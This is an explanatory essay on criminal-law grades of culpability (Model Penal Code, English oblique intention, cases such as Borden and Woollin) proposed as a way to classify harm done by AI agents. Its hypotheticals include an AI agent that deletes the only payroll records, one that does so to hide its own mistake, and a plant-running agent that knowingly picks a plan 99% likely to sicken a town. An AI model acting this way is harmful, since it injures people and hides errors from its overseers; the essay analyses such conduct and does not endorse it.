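# Criminal-law grades of culpability as a way to classify harm caused by AI agents

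## What are grades of culpability, and why use them for harm done by AI agents?

A grade of culpability is a legal category for a person's state of mind about a harm. Lawyers rank the grades by seriousness and use them to distinguish killings, injuries and losses that look alike from the outside. The best-known list is in the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, adopted in 1962 and reissued with explanatory notes in 1985. Its four grades are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The Code does not itself bind courts, but legislatures borrowed heavily from it. Herbert Wechsler, who led the drafting, counted thirty-four new state codes up to 1983 that it had influenced, some much more than others. English law adds a rule for side effects that a person foresaw as virtually certain.

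Criminal law developed grades of culpability for human defendants, but they can also be used to classify harm caused by AI agents. An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little human direction.

### One death, four states of mind

Four drivers each run over and kill a pedestrian. One steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. Another is driving a getaway car and sees a man in the road. He would prefer the road to be clear, but he drives on, knowing that the car will run the man over. Justice Elena Kagan used these two examples in her opinion for four members of the U.S. Supreme Court in *Borden v. United States* (2021), though she did not specify whether the victims died.

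A driver speeds down a residential street, aware that he may well hit somebody but hoping he won't. Courthouse News gives an example of this kind in its report on *Borden*, with a child as the victim. The driver was not practically certain of hitting the child, but he consciously disregarded a substantial risk, and a state court later convicted him of reckless assault. The last driver is looking at his phone and never thinks of the danger, though any careful driver would have seen it.

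There is one dead pedestrian in each story, and the crime differs from story to story.

| Driver | Grade | Offence under the Model Penal Code | Longest ordinary prison term under the Code | Offence in New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers at the neighbour | Purpose | Murder | Life | First-degree murder |
| Getaway driver | Knowledge | Murder | Life | Second-degree murder |
| Speeding driver | Recklessness | Manslaughter | Ten years | Manslaughter |
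| Distracted driver | Negligence | Negligent homicide | Five years | Negligent homicide |

The Code has only three offences for the four grades, because the American Law Institute's Article 210 (Criminal Homicide) treats both purposeful and knowing killing as murder. New Hampshire's legislature, the General Court, separated the two. Under its *First Degree Murder* statute, a person who purposely causes a death commits the gravest of the four offences in the table. Under its *Second Degree Murder* statute, a person who knowingly causes a death usually commits the next most serious, punishable by life imprisonment or whatever term the court orders. Manslaughter and negligent homicide follow in the same chapter of the *New Hampshire Statutes*.

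The table simplifies the law in two places. Both New Hampshire and the Code treat a reckless killing as murder when the circumstances show extreme indifference to the value of human life. New Hampshire also raises a knowing killing to first-degree murder in certain settings, such as an armed robbery in which the robber's weapon causes the death. The getaway driver might therefore move up a row if the facts were bad enough.

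### The guilty act and the guilty mind

Lawyers divide a crime into a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), and most crimes need both. Wechsler (1962) wrote in *On Culpability and Crime* that liability requires an act or omission, but that this alone does not establish culpability.

Under the Code, the guilty act must include either a voluntary act or a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. Reflexes and movements during sleep are not voluntary acts. An omission normally counts only if the person had a legal duty to act, as parents have towards their infant children. Thoughts alone are never an offence. Strict liability offences have no mental requirement, and the Code limits them to minor violations that carry no penalty worse than a fine.

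The drafters also defined an act as a bodily movement, so on a literal reading, an AI agent that opens a valve by sending a command does not act. Anyone who applies the grades to software therefore uses the law's structure without applying the statute itself.

An offence breaks down into elements, rather than simply pairing one act with one state of mind. Each element is either conduct, a circumstance in which the conduct happens, or a result it causes. In the drivers' cases, the conduct is moving the car forward, the circumstance is that somebody stands in its path, and the result is a death. Conduct causes a result only if, at a minimum, the result would not have occurred without it.

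The Code requires a separate judgment about the person's state of mind for each element of the offense. A driver can know that he is moving the car without knowing that a man is lying in front of it. The question "Did he do it on purpose?" therefore can't be answered until someone specifies which element "it" refers to.

Suppose that an AI agent deletes a folder on a company's server, and the folder held the only copy of the payroll records. The agent issued the delete command on purpose, but a log that proves this doesn't prove that the agent had any information about the circumstance (that no other copy existed) or predicted the result (that the staff would go unpaid).

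Grading each element of an offence separately can also change the final grade. The Code's explanatory notes give the example of a person who kills on purpose because he negligently believes he must do so to save his own life. He caused the death purposely but was only negligent about the need for self-defence. When the seriousness of an offence depends on the grade, the Code uses the lowest grade that the evidence supports on any element that matters, so the notes treat this killing as negligent.

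### Ends, means and side effects

A result can be an end or a means in someone's plan. For the driver who hates his neighbour, the injury is an end, because he wants it for its own sake. If a robber instead drives at the only witness to his crime so that she cannot testify, her death is a means. He may have nothing against her, but his plan to stay free works only if she dies.

The getaway driver needs only an open road to escape. If someone had pulled the pedestrian onto the pavement a second earlier, the escape would have gone just as well. The death is a side effect, meaning a result that the plan doesn't depend on.

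Purpose covers harm done as an end or as a means, so the robber who kills the witness to silence him falls in the same grade as the man who kills the neighbour he hates. Harm that is a side effect falls in one of the other grades, depending largely on how likely the person thought it was. A side effect can be both serious and expected, like the death that the getaway driver clearly foresees.

Motive does not determine the grade of culpability. A prosecutor may use motive as evidence of a mental state, but Justia's *The Mental State Requirement in Criminal Law Cases* explains that it is not a required element of a crime. The getaway driver cannot clear himself by showing that he had no ill will toward the pedestrian.

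### What a grade is for

Grades of culpability rank blame. In *Borden*, Kagan listed purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence "in descending order of culpability", and she placed the main divide between knowledge and recklessness. *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's notice of the case in The ALI Adviser, explains that purpose and knowledge involve a deliberate choice, while reckless and negligent people show too little concern about a risk of injury. This fits Justia's remark that the difference between purpose and knowledge usually matters little in practice, since lawmakers tend to blame a person who acts knowing the result as much as one who wanted it. New Hampshire's legislators evidently thought the difference mattered more.

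Grades can also determine sentences, as in *Borden*. Charles Borden pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon. The usual maximum sentence was ten years, but a federal statute set a minimum of fifteen for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". One of the three that the government counted against Borden was for reckless aggravated assault in Tennessee. Under this statute, courts look only at the elements of the earlier offence, not at what the defendant actually did. Five justices, four on Kagan's reasoning and Justice Clarence Thomas on his own, held that a crime for which recklessness is enough is not a violent felony, so the fifteen-year minimum did not apply to Borden.

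Another reason to define grades of culpability is to give fair warning, since people can plan their lives around a rule only if they can tell in advance what falls under it. The American Law Institute listed fair warning among the purposes of defining offences, along with protecting blameless conduct from condemnation and separating serious offences from minor ones on reasonable grounds. Wechsler thought too many judicial decisions on the guilty mind were imprecise in their analysis and inconsistent in their results, and that general definitions would hold every case to the same standards.

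Wechsler's complaint applies rather well to AI. Most descriptions of harm from software use only the words "intentional" and "accidental", and each covers too much. In the payroll example, "accidental" fits an agent that had no information about the missing copy. But people also use it for an agent that estimated a one-in-five chance of losing the records and went ahead, and even for one that was nearly sure of the loss but was pursuing another goal. "Intentional" covers both an agent whose task was to destroy the records and one that destroyed them to hide its own mistake.

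Developers would have to fix different faults in these agents. An agent that failed to predict the loss needs better forecasts, but those would not help an agent that predicted the loss correctly and deleted the folder anyway.

The same template can describe a catastrophe that has not happened. When people warn that a powerful AI system might kill many people, we can ask whether they mean a system that aims at the deaths, one that needs them for some further goal, or one that foresees them and acts anyway. The Code also covers disasters, with an offence titled "Causing or Risking Catastrophe" placed next to arson.

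Classifying what an agent did is separate from punishing it. A historian can argue that a long-dead general killed his prisoners knowingly, even though the general can no longer be punished. The Institute also separated the two, listing one set of purposes for defining offences and another for sentencing and treating offenders. Only the first set is relevant here. Using a grade to describe what an agent did does not require settling whether a machine can have a guilty mind in the full legal sense, or which humans should answer for the damage.

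### The plant case

Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical plant outside a town. Its operators have given it one objective, to maximise output. The agent compares two production plans. Plan A, the dirty one, yields 100 units and, by the agent's own estimate, has a 0.99 chance of making people in the town seriously ill. Plan B, the clean one, yields 97 units and has a 0.01 chance of causing the same illness. The objective does not include illness, so the agent picks plan A.

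A little arithmetic shows how the choice comes about. Let the agent score each plan as

score = output − *w* × (chance of illness)

where *w* is the number of units of output that the objective would give up to avoid a certain outbreak of illness. In the plant case *w* is zero. Plan A scores 100, plan B scores 97, and the estimate of 0.99 drops out of the sum. With a positive *w* the clean plan wins as soon as 97 − 0.01*w* is greater than 100 − 0.99*w*, which happens when *w* exceeds about 3.06. A weight of slightly more than three units of product, set against the health of a town, would have been enough to change the decision.

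An agent of this kind is an indifferent optimizer. It picks the plan that scores highest on its objective, which gives the harm no weight, positive or negative. It therefore acts from neither care nor malice. If the agent were malicious, *w* would be negative and illness would raise a plan's score, so it would choose the dirty plan even when both plans produced the same output. The indifferent optimizer confidently forecasts the illness, so it is not ignorant of the harm, but the forecast has no effect on the score.

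The conduct element is running plan A, the circumstance element is that people live nearby, and the result element is their illness, which the Code's definition of bodily injury expressly includes. The illness is a side effect, because the plant would still produce its 100 units if the town were empty. The agent estimates a 1 in 100 chance that plan A goes ahead and nobody falls ill. The result element would then be missing, but the agent's forecast, objective and choice would be the same.

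"Accidental" is a poor word for an illness that the agent estimated was 99% likely, when a clean plan was available for three units less. "Intentional" is also awkward, because the objective doesn't reward anyone falling ill.

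## What do purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence mean in the Model Penal Code?

"Intentional" fits the plant case badly partly because judges gave the word more than one meaning. Under the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, a person intended a result if he wanted it, however unlikely it was. He also intended it if he knew it was practically certain to follow, whether or not he wanted it. Legislators added words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning, according to H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a note in an online casebook for law students.

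The American Law Institute began work on a replacement in 1952 and considered thirteen tentative drafts before it adopted the Code ten years later. The drafters split the old idea of intent into "purpose", which means wanting a result, and "knowledge", which means being nearly certain it will happen. They defined both in section 2.02, together with recklessness and negligence. European penal codes had long begun with general rules of this kind, as Wechsler pointed out, but American and British legislators had written few of them.

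Section 2.02 opens with the rule that each "material" element of an offense needs its own grade of culpability. An element is material if it concerns the harm the law is meant to prevent, or a justification or excuse for causing it. The court's jurisdiction is not material, so a burglar who crosses a state line without realizing it can't use that mistake as a defense.

### Purpose

A person causes a result purposely when causing it is his "conscious object". A useful test from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff is whether the person would think he had failed if the result did not occur (cited in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code*, 2017).

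The same draft illustrates this with a campaigner for children's rights who blows up a factory that relies on child labour. She is practically certain that the blast will kill the night guard, though she would prefer not to hurt him. His death is not her purpose, because if he called in sick and the factory still blew up, she would have done everything she set out to do. It would be her purpose if she needed him dead to get his keys, because his survival would then wreck the plan.

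A person can act purposely toward a result however unlikely he thinks it is, as long as he thinks it is possible. For example, a poor shot who fires at his enemy from half a mile away, hoping to kill him, acts purposely even if he thinks he has only a one-in-fifty chance.

The Code's definition of purpose is less demanding for circumstances. A person is purposeful about a circumstance if he is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission finds this odd because the Code also defines knowledge of a circumstance as awareness of it, so the line between the two grades disappears. The Commission compares a man who attacks a police officer because she is one with a man who hits his neighbour in a quarrel over a noisy dog, knowing that the neighbour is a police officer. Under the Code, both men are purposeful about the victim's job. The Commission's draft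 would require a conscious desire that the victim be a police officer, which only the first man has.

### Knowledge, and the "high probability" rule

A person knowingly causes a result when he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. The factory campaigner therefore kills the guard knowingly. The drafters gave no percentage for "practically certain". The phrase resembles the "virtual certainty" of English law.

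A person acts knowingly with respect to his conduct and the circumstances around it if he is aware of them. Subsection 7 relaxes this where an offence requires knowledge that a particular fact exists. Being aware of a "high probability" of the fact is enough, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. The rule is aimed at wilful blindness. A courier who accepts far too much money to carry a sealed suitcase and carefully never looks inside can't escape liability by pointing out that he never saw the drugs. But a courier who really believes that the suitcase holds books does escape liability, even if he can see why other people would be suspicious.

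The "high probability" test in subsection 7 applies only to facts that already exist when the person acts. For results, which lie in the future, the drafters kept "practically certain". Suppose the payroll agent, which deleted a folder holding the only copy of a company's records, estimated an 80% chance that no other copy existed and an 80% chance that the staff would go unpaid. If 80% counts as a high probability, the agent's estimate about the missing copy amounts to knowledge. The unpaid wages are a result, and 80% is well short of practical certainty, so for that element the estimate supports recklessness at most.

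The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission criticizes this split. It reads the Code's high-probability rule as easier to meet than plain awareness, so the rule largely replaces the definition of knowledge for circumstances. The Commission's draft requires practical certainty for both circumstances and results.

### Recklessness and negligence

A reckless person "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A negligent person does not notice such a risk, but "should be aware" of it. A driver who speeds down a residential street hoping not to hit anybody is reckless, and a driver who doesn't notice the danger because he is looking at his phone is negligent.

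Recklessness differs from negligence only in that the reckless person is aware of the risk. The Code makes one exception, treating a person as reckless if he got himself intoxicated and so missed a risk that he would have noticed sober.

Recklessness and negligence both require a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Opening an umbrella in a crowd might injure someone, but the risk is too small to matter. Open-heart surgery and building a skyscraper carry substantial risks, but people have good reasons to run them. A surgeon who thinks her patient has a one-in-five chance of dying on the table is not reckless to operate if the patient will soon die without the operation. A man who loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a friend for fun is reckless, even though he imposes a slightly smaller risk of death, about 17%. So recklessness can't be defined simply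 as a range of probabilities below knowledge.

How the justification test works in detail is less clear, and lawyers have argued about three points in particular:

- **What the reckless person must be aware of.** The wording could mean any risk that was in fact substantial and unjustifiable, or a risk that he recognised as substantial, or one that he recognised as both substantial and unjustifiable. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission found no jurisdiction that demands the last of these, and it adopted the middle reading. A person who sincerely thinks that his reasons are good enough can still be reckless.
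- **How "unjustifiable" relates to "gross deviation".** The Code adds that ignoring the risk, or failing to see it, must be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave in the same situation. Read literally, these are two tests. The drafters' commentary treats the justification as one part of the larger judgment.
- **How to apply the test element by element.** If an offence requires recklessness about one element and knowledge about another, it is hard to see how a jury could assess a gross deviation for only part of what the defendant did.

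Because the deviation from reasonable care must be "gross", someone who falls a little short may have to pay damages in a civil case but has not committed a crime of negligence. The D.C. draft would have jurors judge how far short a person fell by considering how severe and how likely the harm was, what legitimate interest the conduct served, and whether anything beyond the person's control made it harder for him to show proper concern for others. These factors can be weighed against each other. According to the Code's commentary, a less substantial risk might be enough for liability if the person had no pretence of a reason for running it.

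The definitions of purpose and knowledge don't mention justification, so a person who had a good reason for causing harm purposely or knowingly needs a separate defence. One is the choice of evils defence in section 3.02, which H2O's *Appendix* reprints. It protects conduct that the person believes necessary to avoid a harm, if that harm is greater than the one the offence exists to prevent. A man who burns a farmer's field to stop a wildfire from reaching a town destroys the crop purposely, since the firebreak works only if the crop is gone, but he has a defence. If he recklessly started the wildfire himself, he loses that defence for crimes that require only recklessness.

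### Several grades in one act

If the campaigner in the factory story instead thinks the guard has probably gone home, and puts the chance that he is still inside at 30%, her culpability differs between the parts of what she does. She sets off the bomb and destroys the factory on purpose, but she is reckless about the guard's presence and his death.

The next few subsections of 2.02 set out which grade an offence requires for each element. Legislators often define a crime without naming any state of mind, and the Code then requires at least recklessness. Negligence is enough only if the legislature has said so. If the legislators name a grade but don't say which elements it goes with, it applies to all of them. Under a law against "knowingly selling counterfeit medicine", the seller has to know both that he is selling the medicine and that it is counterfeit.

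Proof of a higher grade satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a man charged with killing recklessly can't escape conviction by proving that he killed on purpose. Likewise, if the poor shot with one chance in fifty kills his enemy, he meets any requirement of knowledge, although he was far from practically certain that his enemy would die. The grades are ranked by blame, and a person in a higher grade need not hold the beliefs that define a lower one.

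A conditional purpose still counts. A burglar who plans to shoot the householder only if she wakes up has the purpose of shooting her. But a purpose doesn't count if its condition removes the harm the law is concerned with, so a man who means to drive off in his neighbour's car only if she agrees doesn't have a thief's purpose. A person also doesn't need to know that his conduct is a crime, unless the definition of the offence requires it.

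Section 2.03 covers results that differ from what the person intended. A gunman who tries to kill one person but kills another has still killed purposely, because the Code treats the change of victim as immaterial. But the actual result must not be too remote or accidental. If a man invites his rival to dinner to poison him and the rival dies in a car crash on the way, the host would have a strong argument that he didn't purposely cause the death.

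### What the grades do in homicide and assault

Before the Code, most American murder laws followed a 1794 Pennsylvania reform that divided murder into degrees. They also relied on "malice aforethought", an old phrase that covered several states of mind. The American Law Institute dropped both and sorted killings by grade of culpability into murder, manslaughter and negligent homicide. According to the treatise chapter *Criminal Homicide*, negligent homicide was new as a separate offence because the common law did not recognise it. It was meant to replace special laws on deaths caused by drivers and to keep all inadvertent killings below manslaughter.

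The grade of culpability doesn't always determine the offense. A purposeful killing is reduced from murder to manslaughter if the killer acted under an extreme emotional disturbance for which there was a reasonable explanation. A reckless killing is raised from manslaughter to murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to the value of human life.

This second rule is the only one in the homicide law that treats a reckless killing as seriously as a purposeful or knowing one. The drafters thought some recklessness was as bad as knowledge but could not be defined more closely, so they left the jury to identify it. If someone kills during a robbery, an arson, a kidnapping or one of a few other serious crimes, the Code presumes extreme indifference, though jurors may reject the presumption. Under the older felony-murder rule, the killer was guilty of murder whatever his state of mind.

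Court decisions in Washington, D.C., which use the older label "depraved heart" murder, illustrate such killings. The standard examples are firing into a room the gunman knows is occupied, lighting a fire at the front door of an occupied house, shooting into a moving car, and playing Russian roulette with another person. In one case, a driver fleeing the police went through a tunnel at more than ninety miles an hour, turned onto a congested exit ramp and killed someone.

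The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission argues that whether recklessness is "extreme" depends on the reasons for running the risk as well as on how likely the harm is. In the Russian roulette example above, five of the six players survive on average, but a death is still murder because nobody had a decent reason to play. The Commission also worries that jurors who get no guidance will rely on arbitrary or discriminatory considerations. To guide them, it would keep the factors used for ordinary recklessness and require an "extreme" deviation where the ordinary offence requires a "gross" one.

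Alaska's courts have worked in much this way since *Neitzel v. State* (1982). Neitzel had been drinking when he shot a woman, and on one account he was seeing how close he could shoot without hitting her. A jury convicted him of second-degree murder. The appeal court listed four factors for juries to weigh: the social usefulness of the conduct, the size of the risk, how much the defendant knew about it, and what precautions he took. Juries use the same four factors for negligence, recklessness and murder, so they are placing the conduct on a single scale.

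The Code grades assault rather differently, and assault is closer to the plant case, where the harm is illness. Causing bodily injury purposely, knowingly or recklessly is simple assault. Causing it negligently is simple assault only if the person used a deadly weapon. If the injury is serious, the crime is a felony when the person acted purposely, knowingly, or with recklessness that shows extreme indifference. Recklessly putting someone in danger of death or serious injury is a lesser crime, even if nobody is hurt.

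### Where purpose and knowledge part

In all of these offences, a person who acted knowingly is as guilty as one who acted purposely. The difference does matter for people who help others commit crimes.

An accomplice must have "the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence. Suppose a customer tells a shopkeeper which house he is going to burgle, and the shopkeeper sells him a crowbar. The shopkeeper is practically certain that the burglary will happen and that the crowbar will help, but he cares only about the sale. Under the Code's wording he is not an accomplice, though he would be if he had lowered the price to make sure the burglary went ahead. Soliciting a crime and conspiring to commit one also require purpose.

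The purpose must cover the conduct but not necessarily its result. A passenger who urges a friend to race through a town wants the friend to race but doesn't want anyone to die. If the car kills a pedestrian, the passenger's liability under section 2.06 depends only on whether he had the grade of culpability that the homicide offence requires for the death. If he was reckless about the death, he is guilty of manslaughter along with the driver.

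An attempt generally requires purpose, but section 5.01 makes an exception for crimes defined by a result. A person who has done everything needed to cause the result is guilty of an attempt if he believes it will follow, whether or not he wants it to. So if the factory bomb goes off and the guard survives, the campaigner who was sure he would die is guilty of attempted murder. If she had thought there was a three-in-ten chance that he was inside, she would not be guilty of attempted murder, and a prosecutor would have to fall back on reckless endangerment.

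The exception doesn't cover unfinished plans. If the police catch her at the gate with the bomb still in her bag, she hasn't yet done what she believes will kill him. The prosecutor must then show that she purposely took a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. She planned to ruin the factory. Whether she also planned a murder is arguable, and the wording seems to favour her. The drafters also didn't say how strong a "belief" has to be. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission would fill that gap by writing practical certainty into the definition.

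The Commission also sees a difficulty with theft, which the Code defines by the thief's purpose. A man takes his neighbour's food to feed his hungry children, practically certain that the neighbour will never get it back. The Commission thinks it unclear whether he has the purpose to deprive the neighbour of anything, though most people would call him a thief, if a forgivable one. Duff's question doesn't settle the case quickly, because the man would not have failed if the neighbour had somehow got an identical meal back, but the children can't eat food that the neighbour still has.

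### Uneven adoption by the states

How much of this applies in an American court depends on what each state has enacted. Delaware, Hawaii, Kentucky, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania, Oregon and Utah made ambitious revisions to their criminal codes, while Georgia, Kansas, Minnesota, New Mexico and Virginia revised theirs much less. Reform drafts failed in several states, including California and Michigan.

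In 2004, a federal appeals court counted at least twenty-four states that follow the Code's definitions of recklessness and negligence. These states seldom copy the definitions exactly. Seven legislatures left the word "unjustifiable" or its equivalent out of one definition or both, and five left out the size of the risk. Most reformed codes call purpose "intent", which can confuse comparisons with the Code.

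Extreme-indifference murder also varies by state. The Alaska statute in *Neitzel* makes it second-degree murder. That statute requires the person to perform the fatal act intentionally and doesn't use the word "reckless". In Colorado, whose statute appears in H2O's *Homicide*, the nearest equivalent is first-degree murder. The killer must have an attitude of "universal malice" and knowingly do something that creates a grave risk of death. So a grade assigned under the Code doesn't predict what a court in a particular state would call the crime.

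For a harmful result, the Code's own definitions compare as follows.

| Grade | Aim | Awareness | Probability | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The harm is the person's conscious object, as an end or a means | He thinks the harm is at least possible | No minimum | Not part of the grade; he needs a separate defence, such as choice of evils |
| Knowledge | None needed | He is aware that the harm is practically certain | Practical certainty (for an existing fact, a high probability) | Not part of the grade; he needs a separate defence |
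| Recklessness | None needed | He is aware of the risk and disregards it | Substantial risk | The risk must be unjustifiable, and disregarding it a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct |
| Negligence | None needed | He is unaware of the risk but should be aware of it | Substantial risk | The risk must be unjustifiable, and missing it a gross deviation from reasonable care |

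## When does English law treat a foreseen side effect as intended?

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the philosopher Jeremy Bentham described two ways of intending a result. A person directly intends a result if the prospect of it is part of his reason for acting, whether he wants it for its own sake or as a means to something else. He obliquely intends it if he thinks it likely when he acts, but the prospect is no part of his reason for acting.

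Bentham illustrated oblique intention with the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel is supposed to have shot with an arrow on a hunt in 1100. Suppose Tyrrel aimed at a stag, saw the king riding nearby, and thought he was as likely to hit one as the other. If he shot anyway, Bentham wrote, he killed the king intentionally, but only obliquely. Modern English lawyers limit oblique intention to side effects that a person foresaw as virtually certain, so they would call Tyrrel reckless in this case.

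The usual modern example is the insurance bomber. He insures a parcel, hides a time bomb in it and sends it by air, so that he can claim the money when the plane blows up. He would be pleased if the passengers survived, but he knows that they will die.

### Why English law needs the rule

Under the Model Penal Code, the insurance bomber kills knowingly, which is murder. English law has no separate grade of knowledge for results. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, ranks intention highest, then recklessness, then negligence in the glossary of its *Homicide Offences* (2026). In English law, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm (really serious injury). A killer who intended neither is guilty of manslaughter at most, so if "intention" meant only purpose, the insurance bomber would escape a murder conviction.

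English law has no statutory definition of intention, and judges have widened the word's meaning to cover some foreseen side effects. In most trials, the judge tells the jury only to give the word its ordinary meaning, because no question about side effects arises when, for example, a man shoots his enemy in the chest. The Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025), a call for evidence, gives the example of someone who pushes another person off a high cliff without intending, in the everyday sense, to kill him. A jury may still find that the pusher intended the death, because it was virtually certain to follow.

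### From *Hyam* to *Woollin*

The courts took almost forty years to settle on "virtually certain". Lord Steyn traced this history in *R v Woollin* (1998), a decision of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. He began with *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1961), in which a driver killed a policeman who was clinging to his car. The judges held that the driver was guilty of murder if he foresaw death or serious injury as likely, and that he was deemed to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Lawyers strongly criticised the second rule, and Parliament abolished it in 1967. Since then, juries have had to decide what the defendant himself had in mind.

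That left open how likely the defendant had to think the result was. Pearl Hyam set fire to the house of her rival in love, and two of the woman's children died. She said she had only wanted to frighten their mother. The trial judge told the jury to convict her of murder if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable, and they did. The House of Lords upheld the conviction in *Hyam* by three votes to two, but the judges in the majority each gave a different test. One required her to have foreseen the result as highly probable and another as only probable, while the third thought it was enough if she realised there was a serious risk.

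In *Regina v. Moloney* (1985), the House of Lords narrowed the rule. Alistair Moloney, a soldier, had been drinking with his stepfather, who challenged him to see who could load a shotgun faster. Moloney won, and his stepfather dared him to pull the trigger. Moloney fired and killed him, but said he had not aimed. The Lords replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Bridge, who gave the leading judgment, said that foresight would establish intention only if the probability of the result was little short of overwhelming.

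Unfortunately, Lord Bridge also offered trial judges simpler wording. Jurors were to ask whether death or serious injury was a "natural consequence" of the act and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. But a natural consequence need not be likely. Pregnancy is a natural consequence of sex, although most acts of sex don't lead to it.

A year later, in *Hancock and Shankland*, two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge as a taxi on the road below was taking another miner to work. The block killed the taxi driver. They said they meant only to block the road and frighten the miner. The judge put Lord Bridge's two questions to the jury, who convicted both men of murder, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions and the House of Lords agreed. Lord Scarman called the questions misleading because they left out probability. But he didn't want to replace them with a set formula,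 so trial judges had no good answer for jurors who asked how probable the result had to be.

The Court of Appeal set the threshold for foreseen harm at virtual certainty in *Nedrick* (1986), which had almost the same facts as *Hyam*. Nedrick poured paraffin through the front door of a house and set it alight, and a child died. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, put the threshold in a model direction, a form of words for judges to read to juries.

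The House of Lords confirmed the requirement of virtual certainty in *Woollin*. Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill the child or cause him serious injury. The judge first gave the jury Lord Lane's direction, but the next morning he told them it was enough if Woollin had appreciated a "substantial risk" of serious injury. They convicted Woollin of murder. Lord Steyn thought the second wording blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and therefore between murder and manslaughter. The House substituted a conviction for manslaughter.

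### The two parts of the direction

Jurors who receive the *Woollin* direction may not find that the defendant intended death or serious injury unless they are sure of two things:

1. Death or serious injury was in fact a virtual certainty as a result of what the defendant did, "barring some unforeseen intervention".
2. The defendant appreciated that this was so.

Woollin's defence challenged the second part. He claimed that he had not thought about the consequences when he threw the baby. If that was true, or might have been true, he could not be convicted of murder, however hard he threw.

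The first part of the direction matters when the defendant is wrong about the odds. Suppose a smuggler throws a crate overboard to avoid a customs search, believing that the stowaway inside is sure to drown. The crate floats, the harbour is busy, and rescuers would save nine such stowaways out of ten, but this one dies. The smuggler expected the death, but it was not virtually certain, so the jury can't use the direction to find that he intended it. In 2006 the Law Commission recommended a definition without this part, under which it would be enough that the defendant thought the result was virtually certain.

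In the plant case, the agent's forecast of a 99% chance of illness meets at most the second part of the direction. An investigator would also need to check whether the forecast was reliable.

### Is foresight intention, or only evidence of it?

Lord Steyn said the effect of Lord Lane's direction was that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". On this view, jurors who are sure of both parts have found intention. But under the direction's wording, jurors may not find intention unless they are sure of both parts, which makes foresight necessary without establishing that it is enough. Several scholars thought the word "infer" made the direction less clear, so Lord Steyn replaced it with "find", but the argument over whether foresight is enough continued.

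In *Re A* (2000), surgeons asked whether they could lawfully separate conjoined twins, known in court as Jodie and Mary. Without the operation, both girls would die within months. With it, Jodie would probably live, but Mary would certainly die, because she depended on her sister's heart and lungs. Two of the three appeal judges, Lord Justices Ward and Brooke, took *Woollin* to mean that the surgeons would intend Mary's death, so the operation needed a justification. Lord Justice Robert Walker thought the surgeons would not intend it. All three held the operation was lawful.

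The Court of Appeal took the opposite view in *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), holding that foresight of virtual certainty is only evidence from which a jury may find intention. According to a case summary from the LCCSA, an association of criminal defence solicitors in London, a group of youths robbed a young man and later threw him from a bridge into a wide river. One of them testified that the victim had told them he couldn't swim. The trial judge directed the jurors that they had to find intention if they were sure that death was virtually certain and that the defendants appreciated it. The Court of Appeal held that this direction was wrong but upheld the murder convictions, because it could not see how jurors who were sure that the youths knew he would drown and had no plan to save him could have failed to find that they intended his death.

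The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach to accomplices in *Jogee* (2016). Before then, a robber who foresaw that his partner might kill someone could be guilty of the murder. The court held that an accomplice must intend the crime, and that foresight is only evidence of intent. But *Jogee* was about foresight of what someone else might do, which is usually far from certain, so it doesn't settle what the *Woollin* direction means.

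The evidence view is the safer statement of current law, but it leaves unclear what foresight is evidence of. If intention means purpose, the insurance bomber's foresight is evidence of a purpose that everyone agrees he lacked. If intention means something else, the judges have not told jurors what to look for.

In practice, the gap lets jurors be merciful. A father on the top floor of a burning building might throw his baby out of the window, knowing that the fall is virtually certain to seriously injure her but that the fire will certainly kill her. If she dies from the fall, both parts of the direction are met. But hardly anyone would call him a murderer, and a jury can decline to find that he intended to injure her.

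The criminal law scholars Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth, whose criticisms the Law Commission reports, object that jurors have no guidance on when to decline to find intention. One jury could acquit the father of murder and another convict him on the same facts. A jury could also take pity on an insurance bomber with large debts and acquit. The Commission replied in 2006 that this discretion is "the price of avoiding complexity". Tadros would instead define intention narrowly and list separately any other states of mind that are enough for murder. The Model Penal Code does something similar by separating purpose from knowledge.

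The Law Commission's earlier consultation paper, *A New Homicide Act for England and Wales* (2005), considered a more definite solution. One of its two proposed definitions treated foresight of virtual certainty as intention, with a proviso that a person does not intend a result that it was his specific purpose to avoid. The proviso protects the father, who throws the baby to save her, but not the insurance bomber, who does nothing to save the passengers even though he would be glad if they lived.

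Reviewers who use the English rule to classify an AI agent's conduct face the same difficulty as jurors. Because the direction permits but doesn't require a finding of intention, two reviewers could agree on every number in the agent's log and still label the harm differently.

### A plan that may fail

The insurance bomber was sure that his bomb would go off. Suppose instead that he is a poor electrician and puts the chance of an explosion at 40%. An explosion would kill everybody on board, but without one they would all land safely and he would get no money. The chance of death when he posts the parcel is therefore 40%, far below virtual certainty. Read literally, the *Woollin* direction doesn't cover him even if the bomb goes off. The words "barring some unforeseen intervention" don't change this, because he foresaw that the bomb might fail.

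This is hard to accept, because he has the same plan as the competent bomber and the same attitude to the passengers. If he had wanted them dead, his poor wiring would not be a defence, because a person can intend an unlikely result.

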